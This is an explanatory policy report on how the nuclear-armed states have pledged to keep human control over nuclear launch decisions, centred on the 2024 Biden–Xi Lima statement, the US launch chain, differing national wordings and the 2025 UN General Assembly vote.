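# Human control over nuclear launch decisions: what the 2024 US–China statement shows about restraint in AI

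## What does human control over a nuclear launch decision mean?

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Did the two governments promise this because they had little to gain from letting machines make the decision?

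That explanation depends on military utility, meaning how much a weapon or practice adds to a state's ability to deter, fight or survive, compared with its alternatives. A competing explanation is stigma, meaning moral condemnation strong enough to make even a useful weapon or practice hard to adopt. Weighing the two requires knowing what the promise would forbid. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that governments broadly agree on keeping human control but have not defined which actions humans must control.

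### The launch chain

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, carry the leader's decision and transmit launch orders. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, estimates that it has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard it must meet as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never go off by accident or without that order.

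The chain begins with detection, which machines already do almost alone. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority, explains that satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's engines nearly at the moment of launch and send the data to ground stations. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect long-range missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. Software identifies the launch and calculates the trajectory. This software follows fixed rules and sends its results to human operators to validate, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

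Those operators do the second job, assessment. Warning teams at Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace warning organisation, tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They rely on what the Pentagon calls dual phenomenology, which requires evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that one kind of fault is unlikely to affect both. Machines merge the incoming data, but people judge whether to believe it, because it can be wrong. In 1983, for example, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported incoming American missiles.

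If the warning looks credible, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and eventually the president. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that this escalation normally runs from the bottom up. In a massive surprise attack, though, the officers on duty would probably bring in the president at once. The Strategic Command chief would then brief the president on the options, and other advisers would join if anyone could reach them. At this stage people do the deliberating, using machines to carry their voices and the warning data. When the president wants to discuss actual strikes, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference".

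The president then decides how to respond. A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of strike options prepared in advance. Military planners simplified the book after President Jimmy Carter complained that he could not use it quickly, and a former aide compared the result to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can choose one of these options, ask Strategic Command to draw up a new one, or wait for the attack to land before responding. A new plan takes time because lawyers and planners have to review it, and under a missile attack the president might have less than ten minutes in all. In public accounts of the process, no machine takes part in the choice itself. But the president relies on a warning that machines produced and chooses among options that other people wrote, sometimes years earlier.

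To authenticate the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves to the Pentagon's command centre that the caller is the president, but it doesn't unlock the weapons. Staff there convert the order into an encrypted message, reportedly only about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the time of launch and the codes that crews need to verify the order and unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute. Encryption equipment, radios and satellites carry the message.

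Launch crews perform the last step. They take sealed codes from safes and compare them with the codes in the launch message. On a submarine, the launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share control of a squadron of 50. Each crew enters the number of the plan, which computers use to aim the missiles, and at the set time the officers turn their keys to "vote" for launch. Votes from two crews are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. They could launch within two minutes of the order, and nobody could recall them.

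People are involved at nearly every step, but they do different things. The warning teams judge whether the evidence is true, and the president decides what to do about it. The crews mainly check that the order is genuine, which guards against forgery and accident more than it provides a second opinion on whether to start a nuclear war.

### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president doesn't need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. In 2021 General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation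 and a changed order than to refusal.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine also leaves the decision to its president. By most accounts the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have their own command briefcases, but outsiders do not know for certain whether the president needs either man to complete an order. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia referred only to strict oversight by its "highest military and political leadership", according to an unofficial translation in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

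In China, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi commands the armed forces, controls the nuclear arsenal. It is not publicly clear whether its chairman could order a launch alone or would need the agreement of other leaders. India, by contrast, has said that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, as Su and colleagues report. "Human control" can therefore mean control by one person or by a committee.

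### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part in the action. The Arms Control Association traces "human in the loop" to a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 for weapons that select and attack targets.

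The difference is clearest when the person does not respond. Suppose software detects an apparent attack and prepares a launch order. If the order needs a general's approval and the general is dead, asleep or cut off, there is no launch. If the software instead starts a ten-minute countdown that the general may cancel, the launch goes ahead without a response. A government could call either arrangement human control. Su and colleagues warn that each country has its own understanding of the phrase, which might mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else.

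The term "human in the loop" also suits a single weapon better than a nuclear launch chain. With a homing missile, somebody must approve the target at one moment. A nuclear launch has several points where a person could approve, veto or be absent, so saying that there is a human in the loop means little without saying at which points.

### Informing, making and executing the decision

Human control can apply to the information that reaches the leader, the leader's choice, or the execution of the order. In 2022 the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Lima statement refers only to the decision to use the weapons.

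How far apart informing, making and executing a launch decision are in practice depends on where one draws the lines, and the Pentagon's categories do not separate them cleanly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, lists five official functions of nuclear command and control. Monitoring the situation and planning strikes inform the decision. "Force direction", the implementation of orders to use or disable weapons, is execution. "Force management" covers training, deployment and upkeep, which go on in peacetime. But the function called "decision-making" includes assessment, review and consultation, much of which could just as well count as informing.

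The overlap matters most for decision support, software that gathers, sorts or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. If a program ranks the strike options and the president takes the first one, a human has made the decision in the sense of the Lima statement, but it is harder to say whether that human controlled it. Shanahan worries more about decision support than about a machine that launches the weapons itself, because leaders may not know that AI shaped the information they see, and because people under stress tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

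Two former US officials who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the Biden administration read the commitment more narrowly. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, one of them, Chris McGuire, called it "profoundly wrong" to turn the principle into a ban on AI in NC3. He expects AI to help greatly with warning and detection, and wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use the weapons. His reading fits the wording Biden and Xi agreed on. That wording does not address Shanahan's worry that a person can keep full authority over a decision and still make it on bad information.

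### Automation without modern AI

Although the Lima statement came out of a discussion of AI, a state could automate a launch without AI by using a fixed-rule system. Such a system follows instructions that people wrote in advance, and the same input always produces the same output. A machine-learning program instead finds patterns in the many examples that engineers give it and applies those patterns to new cases, often in a way that even its designers struggle to explain.

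A short, fixed rule could send the launch order if radar and satellites both report a large attack and the national command centre has not answered for ten minutes. This would need sensors, a clock and a radio link, all of which existed during the Cold War. People could inspect such a rule, and Mishra and Reiner note that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can predict and verify. But the rule would be only as good as its sensors and the foresight of the people who wrote it. Machine learning might handle messy data better, but it would have very few examples from which to learn what a real nuclear attack looks like, since the world has had few nuclear crises and no exchange of nuclear missiles.

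The same distinction helps explain an apparent conflict over how far AI has already entered NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that narrow AI, built for single tasks, was already used there for monitoring, detection and maintenance. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, because Mishra and Reiner include rule-based warning software. Definitions don't explain all of it, though, because they also cite Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the organisation whose staff help judge whether an attack is real.

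In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they did not limit this to any one technology. Taken literally, their statement applies to a decision made by a simple timer as well as one made by a neural network.

### Launch under attack, second strike and decapitation

Launch under attack is one of three ideas from nuclear strategy that explain why anyone would consider taking people out of the launch process. It means firing one's missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. If a president wanted to use land-based missiles before the enemy destroyed them, every step from detection to launch would have to fit into that time.

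The president has more time to decide if some US nuclear weapons will survive an attack. A force that can survive a first strike and retaliate is called a secure second strike. It usually relies on submerged submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are hard for an enemy to find. The Congressional Research Service notes that US submarine-based missiles might survive an attack on American territory, so the president could delay a response. But some analysts hold that launch under attack was the main option during the Cold War and that the United States built its command system to allow it. A state that doubts whether its forces would survive has more reason to prepare to launch on warning alone, when the evidence is weakest.

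Decapitation is a strike meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order retaliation. This danger is separate from the loss of weapons, because a country might keep every submarine and have nobody left to command them. The United States has backups to help an order get through. Knight-Boyle describes an airborne command post that is always ready to take off within minutes, and a second type of aircraft that can relay the president's order or launch land-based missiles itself if the control centres on the ground fail. In 1961 the country also developed a rocket to broadcast launch codes to its forces from above if leaders could not transmit them by other means, according to Cortino and Murphy.

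These backups protect the link between the person who gives an order and the crews who carry it out. A dead hand is an automatic or partly automatic system that makes retaliation possible after the leadership is gone. Depending on its design, it may still require an officer in a bunker to approve the launch, or it may launch without further human action once the leaders have switched it on.

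## What have the nuclear-armed states promised?

### The Lima statement

The Lima statement is a single sentence that each government published in its own account of the meeting. The White House wrote that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's first English text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same wording except for "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

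The change of verb probably means little. Han and Yang, who covered the meeting in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua, attached the nuclear clause to a sentence about cooperation on AI and wrote only that human control over the decision should be maintained. About three and a half hours after its first text, the ministry posted a second one in English, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). There its spokesperson used "affirmed" and listed the sentence among the "common understandings" the leaders had reached. The second text also included a call for prudence in developing military AI, which the Americans had published but the ministry had left out of its first text.

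In a short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), Xinhua added the words "instead of AI" to the statement about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had used those words. Read literally, Xinhua's version would not cover a launch by a fixed-rule system, but the leaders' own wording does.

Neither president signed a treaty or any other document. The two countries have not agreed on definitions of "human control" or "the decision", or on a procedure for inspecting each other's command systems. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, the European Leadership Network called the sentence an encouraging precedent but noted that it left open how the commitment should work in practice. At a minimum, the group wants leaders to know when AI has produced an assessment and to have the time and authority to disregard it.

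American officials disagree about whether to call the result an agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described it as one (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control for Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't. He considers getting the same sentence into both countries' readouts a win in US–China arms control, and thinks it at least shows a shared intent.

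Sullivan made only modest claims for the statement. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he replied that he didn't believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He wanted to start from a simple principle and build on it, but he would not predict any further steps, and he said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the commitment forward. If he was right that neither country was close to automating a launch, the statement did not stop an existing plan. It is much better evidence of what the two governments were willing to say than of any change in what they did.

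### From a commission's advice to a summit

Chris McGuire, the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, traces the promise to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its 2021 final report, the commission advised the US government to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, and wanted Washington to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states to do the same. The commissioners regarded this as existing US policy, because Pentagon guidance already required the president's explicit authorisation. They also favoured using AI in early warning, where it might help identify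 false detections.

The commission conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but argued that they could still be stabilising, because countries that are confident that others are not building risky command systems have less incentive to build their own. It called this a prisoner's dilemma, but the reasoning fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so confidence in the other's restraint gives it no reason to show restraint itself. A pledge can help in an assurance game, but only if states don't want automated launch for its own sake. The commission noted that leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order would have a reason to automate regardless of what their rivals did, and it doubted that a political agreement could change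 their minds.

McGuire was at the White House in mid-2021 and proposed that the administration make the statement. He remembers Defense Department officials responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He says the sentence got into the review partly because those officials had more important things to argue about. His story supports the view that American officials gave up nothing they wanted. But it is one participant's recollection, years later, and it doesn't show what officials in Moscow or Beijing wanted.

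Britain published its pledge first. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to ensure that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. The ministry warned of "machine-speed escalation" but also thought AI might reduce the risk of miscalculation through better modelling and better-informed decisions. British ministers Lord Coaker (UK Defence Journal, *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*) and Luke Pollard (UK Defence Journal, *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*) have since repeated the pledge almost word for word.

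In August 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint pledge at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. In their working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They described this as consistent with long-standing policy, so they did not claim to be giving anything up.

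The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) followed in October. Vaddi remembers Britain and France adopting their versions after the review, but their public documents came out before it. This may be because a classified version of the review existed before the public one. Kimball (2022), in *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*, complained that the administration had held back the public version for nearly seven months, which would put the classified one before Britain's strategy. It is not publicly known whether the classified version already contained the sentence.

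The Biden administration made its human-in-the-loop commitment in the review, and it applies to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. The commitment closes a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launch. Just before it, the Pentagon explained that the United States can launch under attack but doesn't rely on doing so, because its forces can absorb a first strike, and that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation. A government that believes this has little reason to want a faster decision-maker than the president. But the Pentagon was also making a public case that US forces are safe, so it may have understated how much pressure officials privately expect.

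In February 2023 the State Department sought wider support by presenting a political declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague. The text contained almost the same nuclear sentence, now addressed to "States" in general. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted it in full at the time. By November 2023 drafters had removed it. The summary of the final text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, mentions no nuclear commitment (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023). A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, confirms that the nuclear norms in the original version "were removed". The final declaration had 32 endorsers by 1 November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and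 Autonomy* (2023).

The commentary gives no reason for the removal, and the State Department does not appear to have published one. The CNAS contributor urged Washington to "push for consensus" on the missing norms, which suggests that some governments had not accepted them. It is unclear which governments these were, or whether they objected to the principle or the wording.

China and Russia were then the only nuclear powers recognised by the NPT that had made no such pledge. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from them (The Japan Times, 2024). Fox News quoted him as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." His summary was narrower than the pledge because it left out the steps that inform and execute the decision.

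A September 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) used the broader wording again. Its outcome document, the *Blueprint for Action*, called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Nearly 100 countries took part, including China, which did not sign, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Nearly 60 countries endorsed the text, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan as the nuclear-armed states that endorsed it.

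Two months later, Xi accepted the Lima sentence. Vaddi says the Americans had worked on this for a couple of years. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed only to hold government talks on AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a modest deliverable. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described months of reported resistance before the Lima meeting. When a reporter asked Sullivan how China's position had changed since Seoul, he said Beijing would have to answer that.

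The difference in wording may explain why China refused the Blueprint in September but accepted the statement in November. The Blueprint covered informing and executing nuclear decisions, and Beijing may have found that broader language too intrusive. The November statement covered only the decision itself, and Vaddi called it "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American pledge. But the Blueprint dealt with military AI as a whole, so China could have refused it for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

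China's reluctance also complicates the idea that the promise required no sacrifice, since agreeing should have been easy if Beijing had no wish to automate launches. McGuire points to a different drawback when he observes that Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. A government that values secrecy may hesitate to make any nuclear commitment, even one that rules out something it never intended to do, because it might next be asked for evidence.

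### Statements since Lima

The US Congress put a version of the principle into law in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear use. This gives the principle a firmer legal basis than a posture review, which the next administration can replace. But Congress wrote a statement of policy rather than a flat prohibition, and it did not cover the information that reaches the president.

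In its May 2026 national report to that year's NPT review conference, the Trump administration promised always to keep a human in the loop, both in informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and in executing them. It returned to the Biden-era wording of 2022 rather than the shorter Lima sentence. France recalled the joint pledge of August 2022 in its report to the same conference, under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

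Russia has been more guarded. In a comment on a UN resolution about military AI, which the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, Russia went further on nuclear weapons. It said it ensures that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in that field, according to an unofficial machine translation. That wording does not make the human role exclusive or specify which actions need a person. Since Russia also resists agreed definitions, it can judge for itself whether it complies.

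In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China said that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. It goes further than the Lima statement in one respect, because control over weapons systems could include carrying out an order. But responsibility alone is a weaker requirement than control, because a government can hold an official responsible for a machine's action that the official did not approve beforehand.

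India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, have also made statements. In February 2026 the Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan, responding to the same UN resolution as Russia, noted that some states had committed themselves to meaningful human control over nuclear employment decisions. It said it supports this principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan did not explicitly say there that it had made the commitment itself, although it had already endorsed the broader wording in Seoul.

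The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, does not include Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain how it would decide to use them without giving up that policy. North Korea is also silent, but in its case a 2022 law provides for automatic nuclear retaliation if an attack endangers its command system.

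### How the wordings compare

The table shows which parts of a launch each government's statements cover: informing the decision, making it, or executing it. It is based on the statements' literal wording, not on what the speakers may have meant.

| Speaker and text | Date | Legal force | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, AI strategy | June 2022 | National policy | Not mentioned | Yes, as "political control" | Unclear |
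| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, working paper | August 2022 | Political pledge | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| US Department of Defense, posture review | October 2022 | National policy | Yes | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| US draft declaration on military AI | February 2023 | Non-binding; clause later dropped | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | Non-binding | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
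| Biden and Xi, Lima statement | November 2024 | Two readouts | No | Yes | No |
| US Congress, Section 1638 | Fiscal year 2025 | Statute stating policy | No | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| Pakistan, response to UN resolution | After the 2024 resolution | National statement | No | Yes, as a principle it supports | No |
| China, arms control white paper | November 2025 | National policy | No | Unclear | Unclear; covers "relevant weapons systems" |
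| India, Conference on Disarmament | February 2026 | National statement | No | Yes | No |
| United States, NPT report | May 2026 | National report | Yes | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| Russia, NPT report | 2026 | National report | Unclear | Unclear; human judgment "decisive" | Unclear |
| France, NPT report | 2026 | National report recalling the 2022 pledge | Yes | Assumed | Yes |

Section 1638 is the only statute among these texts, and none of them is a treaty. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, points out that the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear command is not legally binding either.

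The phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing" covers more than "the decision to use" because a leader can make a decision personally while machines do everything before and after it. If software at a warning centre judged that an attack was real, without an officer checking the evidence, and the president then ordered a strike, a human would still have made the decision. That would satisfy the Lima statement but break the 2022 pledge, because judging whether an attack is real is surely critical to informing the president. The Lima statement would also allow a computer to authenticate the order and fire the missiles without any crew, while the 2022 pledge would require people to take part in carrying out the order.

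The Lima sentence and the 2022 wording differ most when a leader gives an order in advance. During a crisis, a president might switch on a system and instruct it to retaliate if an attack destroys the capital. A government could argue that the president made the decision when switching the system on, and that the machine only carried it out after the president's death. The Lima sentence does not clearly exclude this argument. The 2022 wording would also require people to be involved in confirming the attack and sending the launch order, which would rule out a fully automatic retaliation system.

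The broader pledge also has gaps, because the three governments did not define "critical" or say how much a person must do to count as involved. Satellites and software already detect missile launches with almost no human help, and the governments evidently don't believe this violates the pledge. In practice, the pledge seems to require people to check and act on what machines produce, at whichever steps the government considers critical.

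The American commitment of May 2026 is vaguer still. In 2022 the Pentagon promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration still promised a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions, but dropped the words "all actions critical to". Officials may have just been shortening the sentence. Read literally, though, the new wording could allow software to handle critical steps as long as there was one person somewhere in the warning process before them and another somewhere in the launch process after them.

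## Has the promise held since 2024?

The US government has kept repeating the promise in the Lima statement under a president from the other party. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a stronger version when the UN General Assembly adopted one in December 2025. Nobody has shown that a state has broken the promise, though outsiders probably wouldn't know if one had.

### Repetition under a new president

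In Lima, Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep the commitment, but it did. On 31 October 2025 a French diplomat, speaking at the UN for France, Britain and the United States, reiterated their joint pledge of August 2022, according to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). The Trump administration repeated the promise, slightly more loosely, in its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference. Both times the administration followed the American wording of 2022, which covers more of the launch chain than the Lima sentence does. But it made the first promise with allies and the second alone, so neither shows that the understanding with Beijing survived.

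The evidence on Beijing comes from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, during an Asia-Pacific summit. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that both countries agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

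Bessent's version would cover a nuclear launch, which is surely a major military action, along with many conventional operations that Biden and Xi did not address. In other respects it is weaker than the Lima statement. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Being "involved" is less than having control, because an officer who merely checks that a machine's order is genuine is involved in it. He also spoke of decisions that AI "makes", with a human taking part, whereas Biden and Xi spoke of human control over the decision itself. Because he was talking only about AI, his version would not apply to a launch by a simple fixed-rule system.

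There is also less evidence for the Shenzhen agreement than for the Lima statement. After Lima, each government published nearly the same sentence. After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on television but cited no document. He did say "it says that both sides agree", which might refer to a text or might just be a figure of speech. Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Neither news report includes a Chinese confirmation of Bessent's account.

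A different meeting in Shenzhen did produce an official text. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders and issued a joint declaration. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of the names, as the journalist Tom Ozimek reported. The presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The rest concerned reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. None of these points concerns AI. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists the subjects of the three-way talks, based on a Chinese readout and Putin's press conference,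 and AI is not among them either.

The White House has clearly kept the American promise. For now, the only evidence on whether Xi renewed his part of the Lima statement is Bessent's account, which depends on his memory and choice of words.

### A stronger version at the United Nations

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution takes note of the Lima statement and of the French and British pledge, and urges other governments to make similar declarations. It also goes further than Biden and Xi did in four ways.

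First, the Assembly demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. This demand is broader than the Lima statement, which concerns a single decision, and it applies whether or not a system contains AI. Second, the Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into operation, and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asked them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and within the limits of national security, how they carry out those policies. Third, it called for common understandings and confidence-building measures. Finally, it put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

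None of this is binding, and Mexico's diplomat stressed to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, that the draft created no new mechanism and cost nothing. Egypt voted for it but regretted how much ambition the drafters had given up to seek agreement. Its delegate complained that nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

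The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. According to RSIS, India, Pakistan and China abstained. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted against the resolution, and the other three abstained.

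Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record by a disarmament group, shows that the United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. The Assembly voted separately on two paragraphs. One described technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions, hacking and misleading outputs, and passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The other put the subject on the 2026 agenda and passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on the demand for human control, so no government had to vote on that principle alone. Perhaps the opponents did not object to it, or perhaps they did not want to go on record against it.

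### Why nuclear-armed states didn't vote for it

France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the next sentence they restated their own commitment to human control.

The complaint has some merit. The Assembly did mention opportunities, but only for verifying disarmament and for reducing risk in support of disarmament. It didn't mention better early warning, the benefit American officials have in mind. Still, governments with the same concern voted differently. Australia also wanted more balance and more about AI's opportunities, yet it voted in favour because it thought the resolution sent a useful signal about human control, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted in favour, though it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce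 the risk of nuclear war. Japan, an American ally, abstained. An unbalanced paragraph is therefore a weak reason for a government to vote against a principle it has already adopted. RSIS suggests another motive. It says nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even non-binding resolutions can create about how states should behave. This fits better with what the Assembly asked for, because the three governments had already promised human control but hadn't promised to explain to a UN forum how they carry it out.

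Russia's objections were more fundamental. Its delegate called the initiative premature and said that separating AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive. He wanted the discussion to take place mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. He also argued that governments share no definition of AI or of human control, so any declaration on them would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. This criticism is reasonable, since the Assembly defined neither "control" nor "oversight", and if he is right, it applies equally to the Lima statement. Switzerland made a milder version of it, saying that the text did not address what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons. But the resolution called on governments to develop common understandings, which is a reason to support it if the lack of definitions is the main problem.

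India abstained but explicitly kept the principle. Its delegate said that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that some of the concepts lacked a common interpretation, and that AI might improve nuclear command systems. He also objected to moral condemnation of AI in nuclear command, saying that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". A government can evidently accept that machines should not decide on nuclear use without feeling any general revulsion at military AI.

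RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. Pakistan also said the text did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of governments that explained their votes on the text.

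### Keeping the principle while rejecting the text

A state may accept that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons and still vote against a UN text because it covers too much, invites unwelcome questions or comes from the wrong forum. The explanations of vote suggest that this applies to at least four of the nine states: the United States, Britain, France and India all affirmed human control while declining to support the resolution. China and Pakistan had also endorsed some form of the principle elsewhere. Russia's position is harder to judge, because it described the human role as "decisive" in its 2026 NPT report but told the Assembly that such declarations mean little without agreed terms. Israel and North Korea have not stated the principle, so there is no similar basis for reading their votes this way.

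This reply supports a fairly modest conclusion, though, which is that governments still accept human control in wording they chose and can interpret themselves. A commitment is stronger when others have some say over what it means or whether a state has kept it. The General Assembly offered a mild form of outside say, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

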